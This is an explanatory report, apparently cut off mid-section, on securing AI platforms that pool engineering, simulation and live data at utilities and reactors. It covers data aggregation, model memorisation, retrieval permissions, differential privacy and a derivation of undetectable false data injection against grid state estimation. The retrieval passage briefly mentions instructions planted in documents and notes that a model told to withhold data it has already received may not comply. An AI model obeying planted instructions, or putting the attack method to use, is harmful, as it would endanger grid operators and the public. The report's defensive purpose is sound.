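# Security of critical infrastructure when AI platforms combine simulation, planning and operational data

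## What these platforms are and what they connect

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, nuclear plants, waterworks and pipelines whose failure would quickly endanger a country's health, safety or economy. These systems depend on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, accounts and contracts. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, so a command on an OT network can open a circuit breaker or stop a pump.

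An operator usually keeps its equipment's design drawings in an archive, simulations on engineers' workstations, maintenance plans in a business system and live measurements in the control centre. Energy companies, national laboratories and software vendors are now building AI systems that combine these engineering records, simulations, plans and operational data. The term "integrated platform" covers any such system. Combining the data is useful because an engineer who wants to know whether a transformer can carry tomorrow's load needs all four kinds. But an intruder who gets into the platform may also get all four, and an error in one can spread to the others.

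### The layers of a plant's network

Government advice on the subject is recent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security bodies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and operators' legal duties come from other documents.

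The agencies sort the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme that ranks a site's computers by their distance from the physical process. They combine levels 4 and 5, which the table lists separately, as is usual. The examples in the table are from an electric utility.

| Level | What sits there | Example | Typical use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A thermometer in a transformer's oil | Supplies data for training models |
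| 1 | Local controllers | The substation computer that reads the thermometer and switches the cooling fans | Small models that spot anomalies on the device |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), through which operators watch and command remote equipment | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database that stores measurements from plant equipment over time | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
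| 4 | Business systems for the site | The program that issues work orders to repair crews | Language models and agents that speed up office work |
| 5 | The company-wide network | Head-office analysis of data from many sites | Joint analysis of IT and OT data |

Engineers put barriers between levels 3 and 4 so that an infected office computer has no direct route to plant equipment. Office computers are exposed to infection because staff routinely open attachments from strangers. Plant controllers may stay in service for decades, their owners often cannot patch them without stopping the process, and many older ones execute any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. Controllers also have to respond on time, and heavy traffic or a security scan that would not disrupt an office network can slow them down.

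AI has mostly followed this division. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has exported from the plant. An integrated platform needs material from both sides.

### From a thermometer to a recommendation

Utilities collected, displayed and stored equipment readings long before anyone added AI. Suppose the thermometer in a large transformer's oil reads 78 °C at 2 p.m. The substation computer converts the signal to a number and sends it to SCADA, where the operator can see it, and the historian database stores it with a time stamp.

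The historian sends a copy of the reading to the platform's own data store. At this point the platform only reads data. The copy's route matters for security, and the agencies favour pushing data out of the plant network over giving the AI a standing connection into it.

The reading then goes to the digital twin, a computer model of the transformer that the platform updates with data from the real one. The twin uses the cooling design from the engineering file, the current electrical load and the air temperature to calculate that the oil should be at 71 °C. The reading is seven degrees higher, which could mean a failed fan, a blocked radiator or a faulty thermometer.

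A model trained on the histories of similar transformers combines the seven-degree gap with tomorrow's weather and expected demand to forecast how hot the oil will get and how likely the transformer is to fail within the month. Somebody then has to simulate the flow of power with various other lines out of service to find out whether the grid could do without this transformer for a day. Full simulations can be slow, so developers often substitute a surrogate model, a machine-learning model trained to approximate the physical simulation.

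If the grid can run without the transformer, the platform drafts a maintenance plan with a date, a crew and a spare fan from the depot. The operator sees perhaps two lines on a screen, recommending a lower load limit until Thursday's inspection.

From the twin's calculation to those two lines, the platform only gives advice, which a person can ignore. To act, it would need write access, which is permission to change settings or send commands. It might then file the work order itself, start the standby fans or move load to a neighbouring transformer. An operator can let the platform file work orders without letting it send switching commands. The risks differ a good deal, since a mistaken work order wastes a crew's morning, while a mistaken switching command can cut off customers' power.

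The early part of this route already exists at a small research reactor, the AGN-201 at Idaho State University. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Advancing Nuclear Safety*, the reactor's data acquisition system gathers operating measurements, and DeepLynx, a data store the laboratory developed, processes them for the digital twin. Students and laboratory staff demonstrated the twin in August 2023. According to Goff's *Going digital* (2023), the twin is meant to let researchers see how a change would affect the whole system without making that change to the reactor.

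CISA and its partners illustrate the later steps with a fictional case. A company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, using sensor readings and maintenance records, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A failure that the model misses seems worse, and any real assessment should include that risk.

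### What exists and what vendors have announced

Vendors tend to advertise the whole route, from design file to running plant. Their named customers mostly use the paperwork end of it.

Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA announced their "AI for nuclear" collaboration in March 2026. Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* describes tools for four phases of a plant's life: design, licensing and permitting, construction, and operation. The tools use engineering documents, past permits, 3D models, schedules, costs, and sensor data from the finished plant. Microsoft says its permitting tool reduced the permitting process at Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, by 92% and saves the company an estimated $80 million a year. Microsoft gives no baseline for either figure and does not specify whether the 92% refers to staff hours or calendar time.

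Two other customers are using parts of the set. Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the south-eastern United States, has deployed AI agents built with Microsoft's Copilot across its fleet for work that includes engineering and licensing. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through other programs.) Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main centre for nuclear energy research, uses Microsoft's AI to assemble engineering and safety reports under a collaboration it announced in July 2025 (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). For the operating phase, Microsoft describes digital twins that catch anomalies early, "with human operators firmly in control", but it doesn't name any plant that uses them.

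Palantir, a data-analysis company, is vaguer about what its customer has. It launched Chain Reaction in December 2025 with NVIDIA and CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility with about 7 million customers in four states. CenterPoint had already chosen Palantir's software after Hurricane Beryl hit the city in July 2024. Palantir says the utility is now "deploying" Chain Reaction to bring new power supplies online faster and to "improve operational visibility across its critical assets". That phrase could mean a dashboard of construction projects or a live feed from substations, which would carry very different risks. The known inputs fit the first meaning. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the platform scans procurement emails and project documents for signs of delay and suggests responses. Palantir reported no measured benefit at the launch, and it concedes that the software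 cannot directly speed up regulatory approvals, construction or physical grid expansion.

Grid planning tools involve more detailed engineering, and most are still research. Many belong to the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that began in November 2025 and aims to link the government's supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets. The mission's largest stated ambition for the grid is a model that can simulate, in 24 hours, a billion scenarios for adding new loads, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. The team aims to build it over three years with $14.2 million. The model would have to run more than 11,000 scenarios a second, the kind of rate for which developers use surrogate models. The project is part of the wider GridFM community, whose utilities supply operational data, and its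 partners include Con Edison, the New York Power Authority and New York's grid operator.

A second Genesis team works on contingency analysis, the standard check of whether a grid stays stable after losing one component, such as a line or a generator. A big storm can take out several at once, which creates many more combinations to check. A grid of 1,000 components has 1,000 ways to lose one and 499,500 ways to lose two. Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*, reports that the team hopes to do these calculations much faster with AI and will draw on eGridGPT, an earlier language model for system operators.

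The Department of Energy announced a round of smaller awards in July 2026, before it funded the Brookhaven project. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes one project that will develop tools with grid operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026) gives the purpose of the smaller grants as designing and demonstrating research workflows and testing whether AI improves them, which stops short of installing anything in a control room.

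The aLLarMa application from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for utilities, is closer to the control room. It lets an operator ask questions in plain English about alarms and the state of the network, drawing on real-time and stored data. A fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, so a tool that sorts them would be useful. In a March webinar, EPRI (2026) showed a public demonstration site, part of which covers a single substation, and which it labels "early stage". The 2026 version adds "basic suggested actions", so the tool now advises operators as well as giving them information.

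EPRI also says that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", plausible falsehoods such models sometimes produce. Its slides include no test of this. A narrower claim would be more credible, because even when a database query returns the exact alarm records, the model still writes the explanation beside them and can get it wrong. Utilities can run aLLarMa on their own server with no internet connection, or in a private cloud with access to a commercial model.

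In the same webinar, EPRI presented Raphson, an assistant for grid studies. After an engineer states an objective and approves a scope of work, a group of AI agents pulls in local files, sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple modelling errors and writes the report. One agent handles protection studies, which concern the relays that trip circuit breakers during a fault. Its listed tasks include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings. EPRI classes the protection work as a research experiment, and the agents work with study models. But utilities eventually load the settings from such studies into real relays, so a planning tool with no connection to the plant can still affect it through the people who use its output.

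### Prometheus and the step to action

Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads within the Genesis Mission, is the closest to the full integrated platform. When it announced its partnership with NVIDIA, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) said the project aims to use AI to design, license, manufacture, build and operate reactors, at least doubling the speed of deployment and cutting operating costs by more than half. By July, when the Department of Energy selected the project for $60 million over three years, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International was reporting more ambitious targets, including a tenfold cut in design and licensing time and half the operating staff. The funding depends on appropriations by Congress, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026).

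The team has a prototype so far. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, the project's public page, gives March 2027 as the target for a first production version. Customers will be able to rent the platform as a cloud service or run it behind their own firewall. Nuclear Engineering International credits the team with AI control of a simulated small reactor, engineering analysis that takes hours instead of days, AI-designed hardware in a working test reactor, and the first digital twin of an operating reactor. The digital twin is probably the AGN-201 one from 2023, which predates the Genesis Mission.

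Prometheus will take in an unusually wide range of data. The laboratory plans to use decades of government nuclear records and measurements from its own reactors. One of these, MARVEL, is expected to be running by late 2027, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). The reactor developer X-energy is contributing its proprietary reactor and fuel designs. The project page describes an advisory role for AI in operations, despite the heading "Autonomous Operations". The AI is meant to monitor, detect anomalies and recommend actions under human oversight.

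In describing its work with Amazon's cloud division, Idaho National Laboratory called a digital twin fed with near real-time reactor data an important step toward using AI for autonomous operation. The laboratory has also tried a small version of this with PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, which it linked to its own supercomputers and to a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely through an automatic control loop. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, a kind of AI that learns by trial and error, running in simulation software.

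The American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* explains that the reactor's digital twin and the Idaho computers calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them as instructions, so nobody in Indiana moved a rod by hand. The adjustments were meant to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. Microsoft's *Powering America's Genesis Mission* presents the work as proof that the cloud can enable "autonomous remote operations for nuclear power generators". This overstates the result, since PUR-1 generates no electricity and the AI's instructions went to an auxiliary rod. Still, a cloud-linked AI system has already issued commands that moved part of a real reactor.

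### What there is to protect

Security specialists divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA and its partners take their definitions of these terms from NIST, the US standards institute. Confidentiality means only authorised people see the information. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means people can access it reliably and in time.

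In the hot transformer example, confidentiality fails if an outsider learns from the maintenance plan which substation will be short of a transformer on Thursday. Integrity fails if someone changes the reading from 78 °C to 71 °C, so that the twin detects no problem. Availability fails if the platform goes down, for example on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the operator most needs the forecast.

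Plants also need a fourth property, physical safety, which NIST defines as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. This changes the order of priorities. An office that suspects an intrusion can usually lock the affected system while it investigates, but a control room has to keep the grid running, so cutting off a suspect platform can itself do harm if the staff rely on it. Physical safety can also fail when the other three properties are intact. If the forecast underestimates tomorrow's heat, a platform that has accurate data and has not been attacked can still recommend a load that is too high for the transformer.

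## What pooled data exposes and how access can be limited

The hot transformer's maintenance plan isn't much use to an outsider on its own. They would also want to know whether the utility owns a spare, how much load the neighbouring transformer will carry, and who loses power if that one fails too. A utility normally keeps this information in a stores database, a load forecast and a network diagram, each belonging to a different department, but an integrated platform makes all three searchable in one place.

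### Harmless apart, sensitive together

Security agencies call this data aggregation risk. In September 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies issued *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which defines it as the risk that attackers combine pieces of information to gain a capability that no single piece would give them. The centre calls what the combination holds "latent intelligence".

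The rules for the North American grid already protect some collections of data whose individual items are not protected. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, has a protected category for information that someone could use to break into or threaten a grid control system. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) excludes device names and single IP addresses without context from this category, since neither is a threat by itself, but includes "collections of network addresses" and the layout of the network.

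A rule like this suits documents better than it suits a platform, because a platform makes new collections on request. If an engineer asks for every relay of a certain model across 40 substations, the answer is a new collection that nobody has classified, even though somebody had reasonably judged each source file harmless.

The UK centre sorts OT information into five groups. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of why each group would matter to an attacker who already had information from some of the others.

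| Group | Examples at an electric utility | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design information | Network diagrams, device configurations, site locations | How the parts fit together |
| Business information | Service areas, customer locations, supplier contracts | Who depends on which equipment |
| Identity and authorisation data | Accounts, encryption keys, access lists | Whose access would be enough |
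| Operational data | Sensor readings, alarms, performance forecasts | What normal looks like, and when the system is under strain |
| Cyber and safety risk assessments | Penetration test results, hazard studies | Which weaknesses the operator already knows about |

An integrated platform needs design, business and operational data, but not encryption keys or passwords. It should receive a risk assessment only if a particular task requires it.

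### Long-lived files and short-lived readings

CISA and its partners divide OT data by how long it stays useful. Engineering configuration data covers network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams, schematics and sequence-of-operations documents. It has lasting value to an attacker because plants change slowly. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued in October 2024, gives the example of knowing that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. That fact is unlikely to change within five years and may hold for 20 or more.

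This makes a leak of engineering files hard to repair. A utility can reset all its stolen passwords in a day or two, but if its protection scheme were stolen, it would have to re-engineer its substations, which in practice it won't do. The Australian centre compares an attacker's deep knowledge of an OT system to prepositioning (gaining a foothold in a network for later use) and thinks it deserves a comparable response.

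Most process measurements, such as voltages, temperatures and flow rates, are useful only briefly. An outsider could learn almost nothing from a month-old reading showing that the oil was 78 °C at 2 p.m. Long runs of readings reveal more because they show when a plant is under the heaviest load and how its controls react.

CISA and its partners warn that an AI model trained on the readings may retain them in statistical form. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training records, and a large model can fit some records so closely that it can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is most likely with records that are unusual or that appear many times. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a survey of AI at electric utilities by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), lists two related attacks. Model inversion recovers information about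 the training data from the model. Membership inference, as researchers usually define it, determines whether a particular record was in that data.

If a utility trains a load-forecasting model on five years of readings from a substation that serves one factory, the model has to learn the factory's shift pattern to predict the load. That pattern stays in the model even if the data historian deletes the readings on schedule.

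Neither CISA nor Stewart and colleagues give a measured case of a utility's model leaking data this way, so the size of the risk is uncertain, though it surely depends on the model. A forecasting model with a few thousand parameters is too small to store years of readings exactly, while a language model further trained on a utility's engineering documents might reproduce parts of them. The difference matters most for the long-lived files. Staff can delete a drawing from a searchable store or restrict who sees it, but removing it from a trained model generally requires retraining the model. This is a good reason to keep engineering files out of the AI's training data and let it look them up when needed.

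### Why sabotage takes knowledge of the process

CISA and its partners also warn that attackers can use centralised operational data "to create a more targeted engineering impact". Engineers design power grids and plants to survive equipment faults and operator mistakes, so a random command will often cause only a brief disturbance that automatic protection contains and staff reverse. To cause lasting damage on purpose, an attacker who has broken into a control network also has to know which equipment matters, what it can withstand, how the protection will respond and what the operators will see.

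The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The worm infected about 100,000 computers but physically harmed almost none of them, because it acted only on one particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Many analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

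Stuxnet's makers needed to know what equipment the plant used, how its controllers were set up and what its normal readings looked like. Even with a state's resources, they still had to collect this information about a secret site. An operator's integrated platform would keep the same kinds of information organized and up to date.

Current evidence of attackers studying processes comes mostly from Dragos (2026), a US company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks. In February it reported that intruders had moved from targeting isolated devices to mapping entire control systems. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), its summary of the findings, describes several groups under the company's own code names:

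- KAMACITE, which Dragos links to the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016, probed industrial devices in the United States between March and July 2025. It went after operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. Those are parts of a control loop, the chain in which a sensor reports, a controller decides and a device acts.
- VOLTZITE used engineering workstations to extract configuration files and alarm data, and looked into what makes a process stop.
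- AZURITE also targets engineering workstations and takes similar files, which Dragos considers useful only for disrupting operations.

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, argues that intruders are learning industrial processes well enough to disrupt them while companies add AI to networks they can barely monitor. Dragos sells security products that address this problem, and its figures come from its own customers and investigations, which aren't a random sample of industry. KAMACITE's American activity was also reconnaissance, far short of an outage. But the details are specific, and a related group, ELECTRUM, did attack Polish wind and solar installations in December 2025.

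These intruders took files from the machines where engineers kept them, and none needed an AI platform. Pooling the data would save such a group some work, though nobody seems to have measured how much. It could also make the files easier to reach. ASD's ACSC notes that attackers often don't have to enter the well-protected plant systems, because the OT data they want is available on the business network. A platform on that network would add to what they can find there.

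### Simulations and stolen accounts

A platform that runs simulations can also produce sensitive information that none of its files contained. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US officials describe how AI helps them find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. A planner can use those results to decide where to put the next spare transformer or which line to reinforce first, but an attacker could use them to identify which losses the grid could least absorb.

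Suppose a study of a 1,000-component grid finds that losing both components in any of 12 pairs would black out a city. The list of pairs is far more sensitive than the model used to find them, and it is short and easy to copy. The software will run the study for anyone with a planner's access rights, including a disgruntled planner or an outsider using a planner's password.

Dragos says that 73% of all the incidents it has responded to involved compromised credentials for a VPN, the encrypted connection that remote staff use, or for a jump host, the gateway computer through which they reach the plant network. Someone who stole a grid model used to need specialist software and the training to use it. An assistant like EPRI's Raphson, which sets up batches of grid studies from a stated objective, would give someone with a stolen account much of that skill.

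A ranking of bad outages doesn't give anyone the means to cause them, and some of it goes out of date as power flows change from day to day. Still, an operator has good reason to protect the results more tightly than the inputs. It can separate permission to run one planned study from permission to search the whole grid for weak points, and require a second person to approve the wider search. The UK National Cyber Security Centre recommends stronger login checks for high-value information, such as multi-factor authentication, which make a stolen password much less useful.

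Insiders are harder to stop. A planner who runs contingency studies every day needs permission to run them, and a study run for a malicious purpose looks like any other. The operator has to rely on approvals, logs and someone to review the logs. Detection of this kind is currently weak. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, the testers misused tools already on the client's systems without setting off an alert.

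### A contractor asks about a circuit breaker

Data can leak without theft or malice. Suppose a contractor services circuit breakers and has clearance for maintenance logs only. The utility has an AI assistant that answers questions from company documents. To prepare the assistant, a program used a service account (a login for software rather than a person) to read every document the company has. The program split the documents into short passages and stored them in an index that can rank passages by how closely their meaning matches a question.

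The contractor asks why breaker 14 tripped twice in March. The index is set to pass the three closest passages to the language model, which uses them to write the answer. The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Closeness | May the contractor read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March log: breaker 14 tripped twice, crew found no damage | 0.91 | Yes |
| Protection settings of the relay that trips breaker 14 | 0.88 | No |
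| Study of how that relay coordinates with its neighbours | 0.84 | No |
| Work order: replace a worn spring in breaker 14 | 0.79 | Yes |
| April log: breaker 14 tested after repair | 0.72 | Yes |

The model receives the log entry, the protection settings and the coordination study, and writes an answer explaining at what current the relay trips and how long it waits for the next relay to act. The contractor's question was reasonable, and the index ranked the passages correctly. The mistake was that the platform searched with the service account's rights, which cover everything, instead of the contractor's much narrower rights.

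To prevent this, the platform checks the contractor's permissions for the original documents at the moment of retrieval and drops every passage the contractor could not have opened directly. The model then receives the March log, the work order and the April log. Its answer is less complete, but it contains only information the contractor was already cleared to read.

If the access check comes before the model receives any text, the protection settings cannot appear in the answer, however the contractor words the question and whatever instructions an attacker may have planted in a document. Some designs instead give the model everything, including the settings, and tell it not to reveal them. This is much weaker because it relies on the model following that instruction every time.

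A check at retrieval can still fail if it relies on outdated permissions. If the index copied everyone's permissions in January and the contract ended in June, the contractor may still have access in July, so the platform should consult the live permissions. Summaries can also expose restricted data. An AI-written digest of the week's work might quote relay settings and then be saved in the maintenance folder, where the contractor can read it. A digest therefore needs the strictest label of any document that went into it. So does a stored answer, if the platform reuses one person's answer for the next person who asks.

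Log entries also have to identify both the AI and the user who made the request. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep access logs for AI systems, track data leaving the network by device and identity, and inspect prompts and outputs for sensitive material. They also advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of users and machines. If the platform records only its service account, the log will show one account opening thousands of files a day, and an investigator won't be able to tell whose question led to which file.

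Checking rights at retrieval applies the principle of least privilege, under which people get access only to what their work requires. It doesn't stop someone who logs in with a protection engineer's stolen credentials. It also doesn't help if the utility trained the model on the settings, because the model can then produce them without retrieving anything. The contractor's permitted records can also reveal more in combination, since 300 maintenance logs may show which breakers are least reliable.

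### Putting less into the platform

A platform cannot leak data that it does not hold, so the simplest limit is minimisation, which means collecting only what a task needs. Forecasting the transformer's temperature requires oil temperatures, electrical load, weather and the cooling design, but not the network address of the substation computer or the relay settings. CISA and its partners advise keeping sensitive data out of AI models where possible, especially models hosted by an outside company, and they prefer to send summaries or selected values out of the plant network. The UK centre adds that staff should strip sensitive material from anything that leaves and confirm that it may be stored outside. Minimisation conflicts with vendors' promises to answer questions nobody has thought of yet, which encourage operators to keep all their data.

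As a compromise, the operator can keep protection settings, customer data and live measurements in separate compartments with different readers, and join them only for approved work. A stolen account then opens only one compartment. ASD's ACSC goes further for the most critical OT data, which it would ideally keep in a repository cut off from both the corporate network and the internet. The drawback of compartments is that some useful questions need data from more than one, and an engineer in a hurry may export two files to a laptop to answer such a question.

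On-site hosting keeps the data and the model on the operator's own computers. Buyers of Prometheus and aLLarMa will be able to choose it. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private AI system that Dairyland Power Cooperative launched in March 2025 as a safer option than public models. Dairyland now offers it as a service to other rural cooperatives, but it is not in-house for them because their questions go to another company's system. Even at Dairyland, the data may not stay entirely in-house, since one use has inspectors wear smart glasses linked to both VoltWrite and Microsoft Teams, a cloud service. On-site hosting keeps an outside vendor's staff away from the data but does not reduce insiders' access. It also requires skills that smaller utilities often lack, which is why they tend to buy from third parties.

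Federated learning lets utilities train a model together without pooling their records. Transformer failures are rare, and Stewart and colleagues point out that a utility with only a dozen examples may be unable to train a useful model from data alone. Several utilities together might have enough examples, but they may not want to share them. Instead, each utility trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the model's updated internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more weight to utilities with more data, and returns the result for another round. If one utility has 300 transformers and arrives at 0.8 for some number in the model, and another has 100 and arrives at 0.4, the weighted average is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7.

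Federated learning keeps records with their owners, which reduces exposure but doesn't end it, because the model updates depend on the records and can reveal something about them. A similar idea for digital twins, in which each owner would run its own part and connect it to the others, is at an earlier stage. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, a research review by Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), lists the effect of such federated designs on users' trust as a question for future work.

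An operator may not need to share real data to have software developed and tested. Researchers build synthetic grid models, which are fictional networks with realistic numbers of lines, generators and loads. One from Texas A&M University covers the area of Texas with 2,000 connection points and copies no real utility's network. Developers can publish such a model without revealing anything about a particular substation to attackers. But an operator cannot use a synthetic grid to predict whether its own transformer will handle tomorrow's load. Stewart and colleagues report that simulated training data tends to leave out odd cases that occur in practice, and that its inaccuracies can add up to margins of around 10%. A tool developed on synthetic data therefore still needs testing at the operator's own premises, on the real grid.

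Operators who do use a cloud can limit access with confidential computing. Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing confines that step to an isolated area of the hardware, which is meant to keep out even the cloud company's administrators, and lets the customer verify which program is running there. Researchers have broken into several generations of this hardware, usually with considerable effort. Even perfect isolation doesn't stop the program from giving answers to whoever has logged in, so the contractor in the example would still have received the protection settings.

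### Hiding one household's electricity use

Smart meters add personal data to the platform. A household's hourly consumption shows when people get up, go to work and go on holiday. Stewart and colleagues recommend that utilities aggregate or anonymise the readings before using them in AI models. Anonymising alone is unreliable. Lam and colleagues warn that when data from several systems is combined, an attacker can link the records and re-identify people in a dataset without names. For example, meter readings with no address may still be traced to a house if it is the only one on the street that charges an electric car at 3 a.m.

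Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit this. The utility adds enough random noise to each figure it releases that the result is almost as likely with any one customer's data as without it. A number called epsilon sets how close those two probabilities must be, and a smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. For any two datasets that differ in one customer, no result may be more than e^epsilon times as likely under one as under the other. With epsilon at 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so seeing the released figure can shift an observer's odds about a customer only modestly.

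In the commonest method, the amount of noise follows from a short formula:

noise scale = sensitivity / epsilon

Sensitivity is the most that one customer's data can change the answer. If the utility releases the total load on a line and no customer can contribute more than 10 kW, the sensitivity is 10 kW. With epsilon at 0.5, the noise scale is 10 / 0.5 = 20 kW, which is also the average size of the error.

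An error of 20 kW matters more when the total is small. On a feeder, a line that carries 5,000 kW to a whole district, it is 0.4%, which a planner would hardly notice. On a street transformer with a load of 50 kW, it is 40%. About one figure in twenty will be off by more than 60 kW, so the released load of that transformer could even be negative. Differential privacy therefore works well for districts but badly for the last transformer before the house, where a utility checking for overloads from electric cars would most like detail.

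Repeated releases require more noise. If the utility publishes 24 hourly totals and wants an epsilon of 0.5 for the whole day, each hour gets a twenty-fourth of it, and the noise scale rises to 480 kW, or 9.6% of the feeder's load. Other kinds of noise add less error in return for a slightly weaker guarantee. Large customers also increase the noise required. A supermarket that can draw 300 kW would raise the scale for a single release to 600 kW, unless the utility leaves it out or caps its contribution and accepts a wrong total.

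The guarantee covers only what individual customers contribute, so it does not protect the feeder's route, capacity or relay settings. In the example, the feeder's load is still accurate to within about 0.4% on average, which would be useful to a saboteur as well as a planner. Adding noise to the engineering files would not be a safe fix, because a relay with a randomly altered setting could fail to clear a fault. Protecting the layout of the grid therefore requires limits on access.

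### The case for one store

Pooling arguably makes data safer, because data kept outside a platform is usually not well guarded. ASD's ACSC lists places where operators should look for stray copies of OT data, including vendors, consultants, service technicians, emails, laptops, corporate backups and the cloud. Antivirus software may also send files out of the network for analysis without anyone intending it. Nobody audits all of these, and a file that a consultant took home in 2014 may still describe a substation accurately.

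The UK centre and its partners therefore want operators to build a "definitive record", a continually updated account of their OT systems with version control and an audit trail. In the same document, they define data aggregation risk and warn that the record will be a high-value target. They still recommend it because they reason that an operator cannot protect systems it does not know it has. On AI, Stewart and colleagues similarly argue that a single source of truth helps a utility enforce its rules uniformly. A central store is also easier to fit with alarms. ASD's ACSC suggests canary tokens, which are decoy files or markers that raise an alert when someone accesses them.

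The argument is strong where the platform replaces the scattered copies, but often it won't. If the copies on the consultant's laptop and in old email attachments remain after the platform goes live, the operator has all its old leaks plus a new store that holds everything. The argument also depends heavily on the platform being well governed. Lam and colleagues found inconsistent access control and insufficient audit among the governance problems of digital twins that span several organisations. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that only 30% of OT networks have visibility, meaning that someone can see what is happening on them, while its launch summary reports that 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring. The company doesn't reconcile the figures, but by either one most operators would struggle to notice a slow theft. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite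 and Kolasky (2026) argue more broadly that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks.

The definitive record is also smaller in scope than an integrated platform. It describes the system as built, and few people need to read it on a given day. An operator can get most of the benefit by keeping one catalogue of where every document is and who may open it, while keeping the protection settings in a compartment that the AI assistant cannot search. Protection engineers would still find their settings, and an auditor would have one list to check them against.

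## How false data misleads the platform

A platform can give bad advice if its readings are wrong, even if it leaks no data. Sensors fail often enough that control centres have cross-checked their readings for decades. The usual method is good at finding a broken sensor but much weaker against someone who carefully chooses false readings.

### Checking readings against each other

A grid operator needs to know the voltage at every point in the network and the power on every line. Sensors cover only part of this, and each has a small error. State estimation calculates the condition of the whole grid from the readings there are, and its results feed contingency analysis and the programs that decide how much each generator should produce. In its simplest form it starts from one equation:

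z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, and e is the sensors' errors. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each sensor should read in a given state. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, so it comes from the engineering files. This is the linear, or "DC", model. The more accurate "AC" model replaces Hx with nonlinear equations, but the reasoning is similar.

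The grid has more sensors than unknowns, so the readings can contradict each other. The software picks the state that makes the squared differences between actual and expected readings add up to as little as possible. If all sensors are equally accurate, this least-squares estimate is:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The software then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the measurements and the values the estimate predicts. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold based on the sensors' normal errors and accept some false alarms.

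Suppose sensors A and B both measure x, sensor C measures 2x, and the true x is 10. H is then the column (1, 1, 2), and HᵀH is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Accurate readings of 10, 10 and 20 give an estimate of (10 + 10 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 10, with a residual of zero. If sensor A drifts to 11, the estimate rises to 10.17 and the residual's length rises to 0.91, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Sensor A's reading fits worst, so the software discards it and the estimate returns to 10.

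### An error that fits the equations

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found errors that this test cannot detect. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residual hasn't changed, so if the original readings passed, the false ones pass too.

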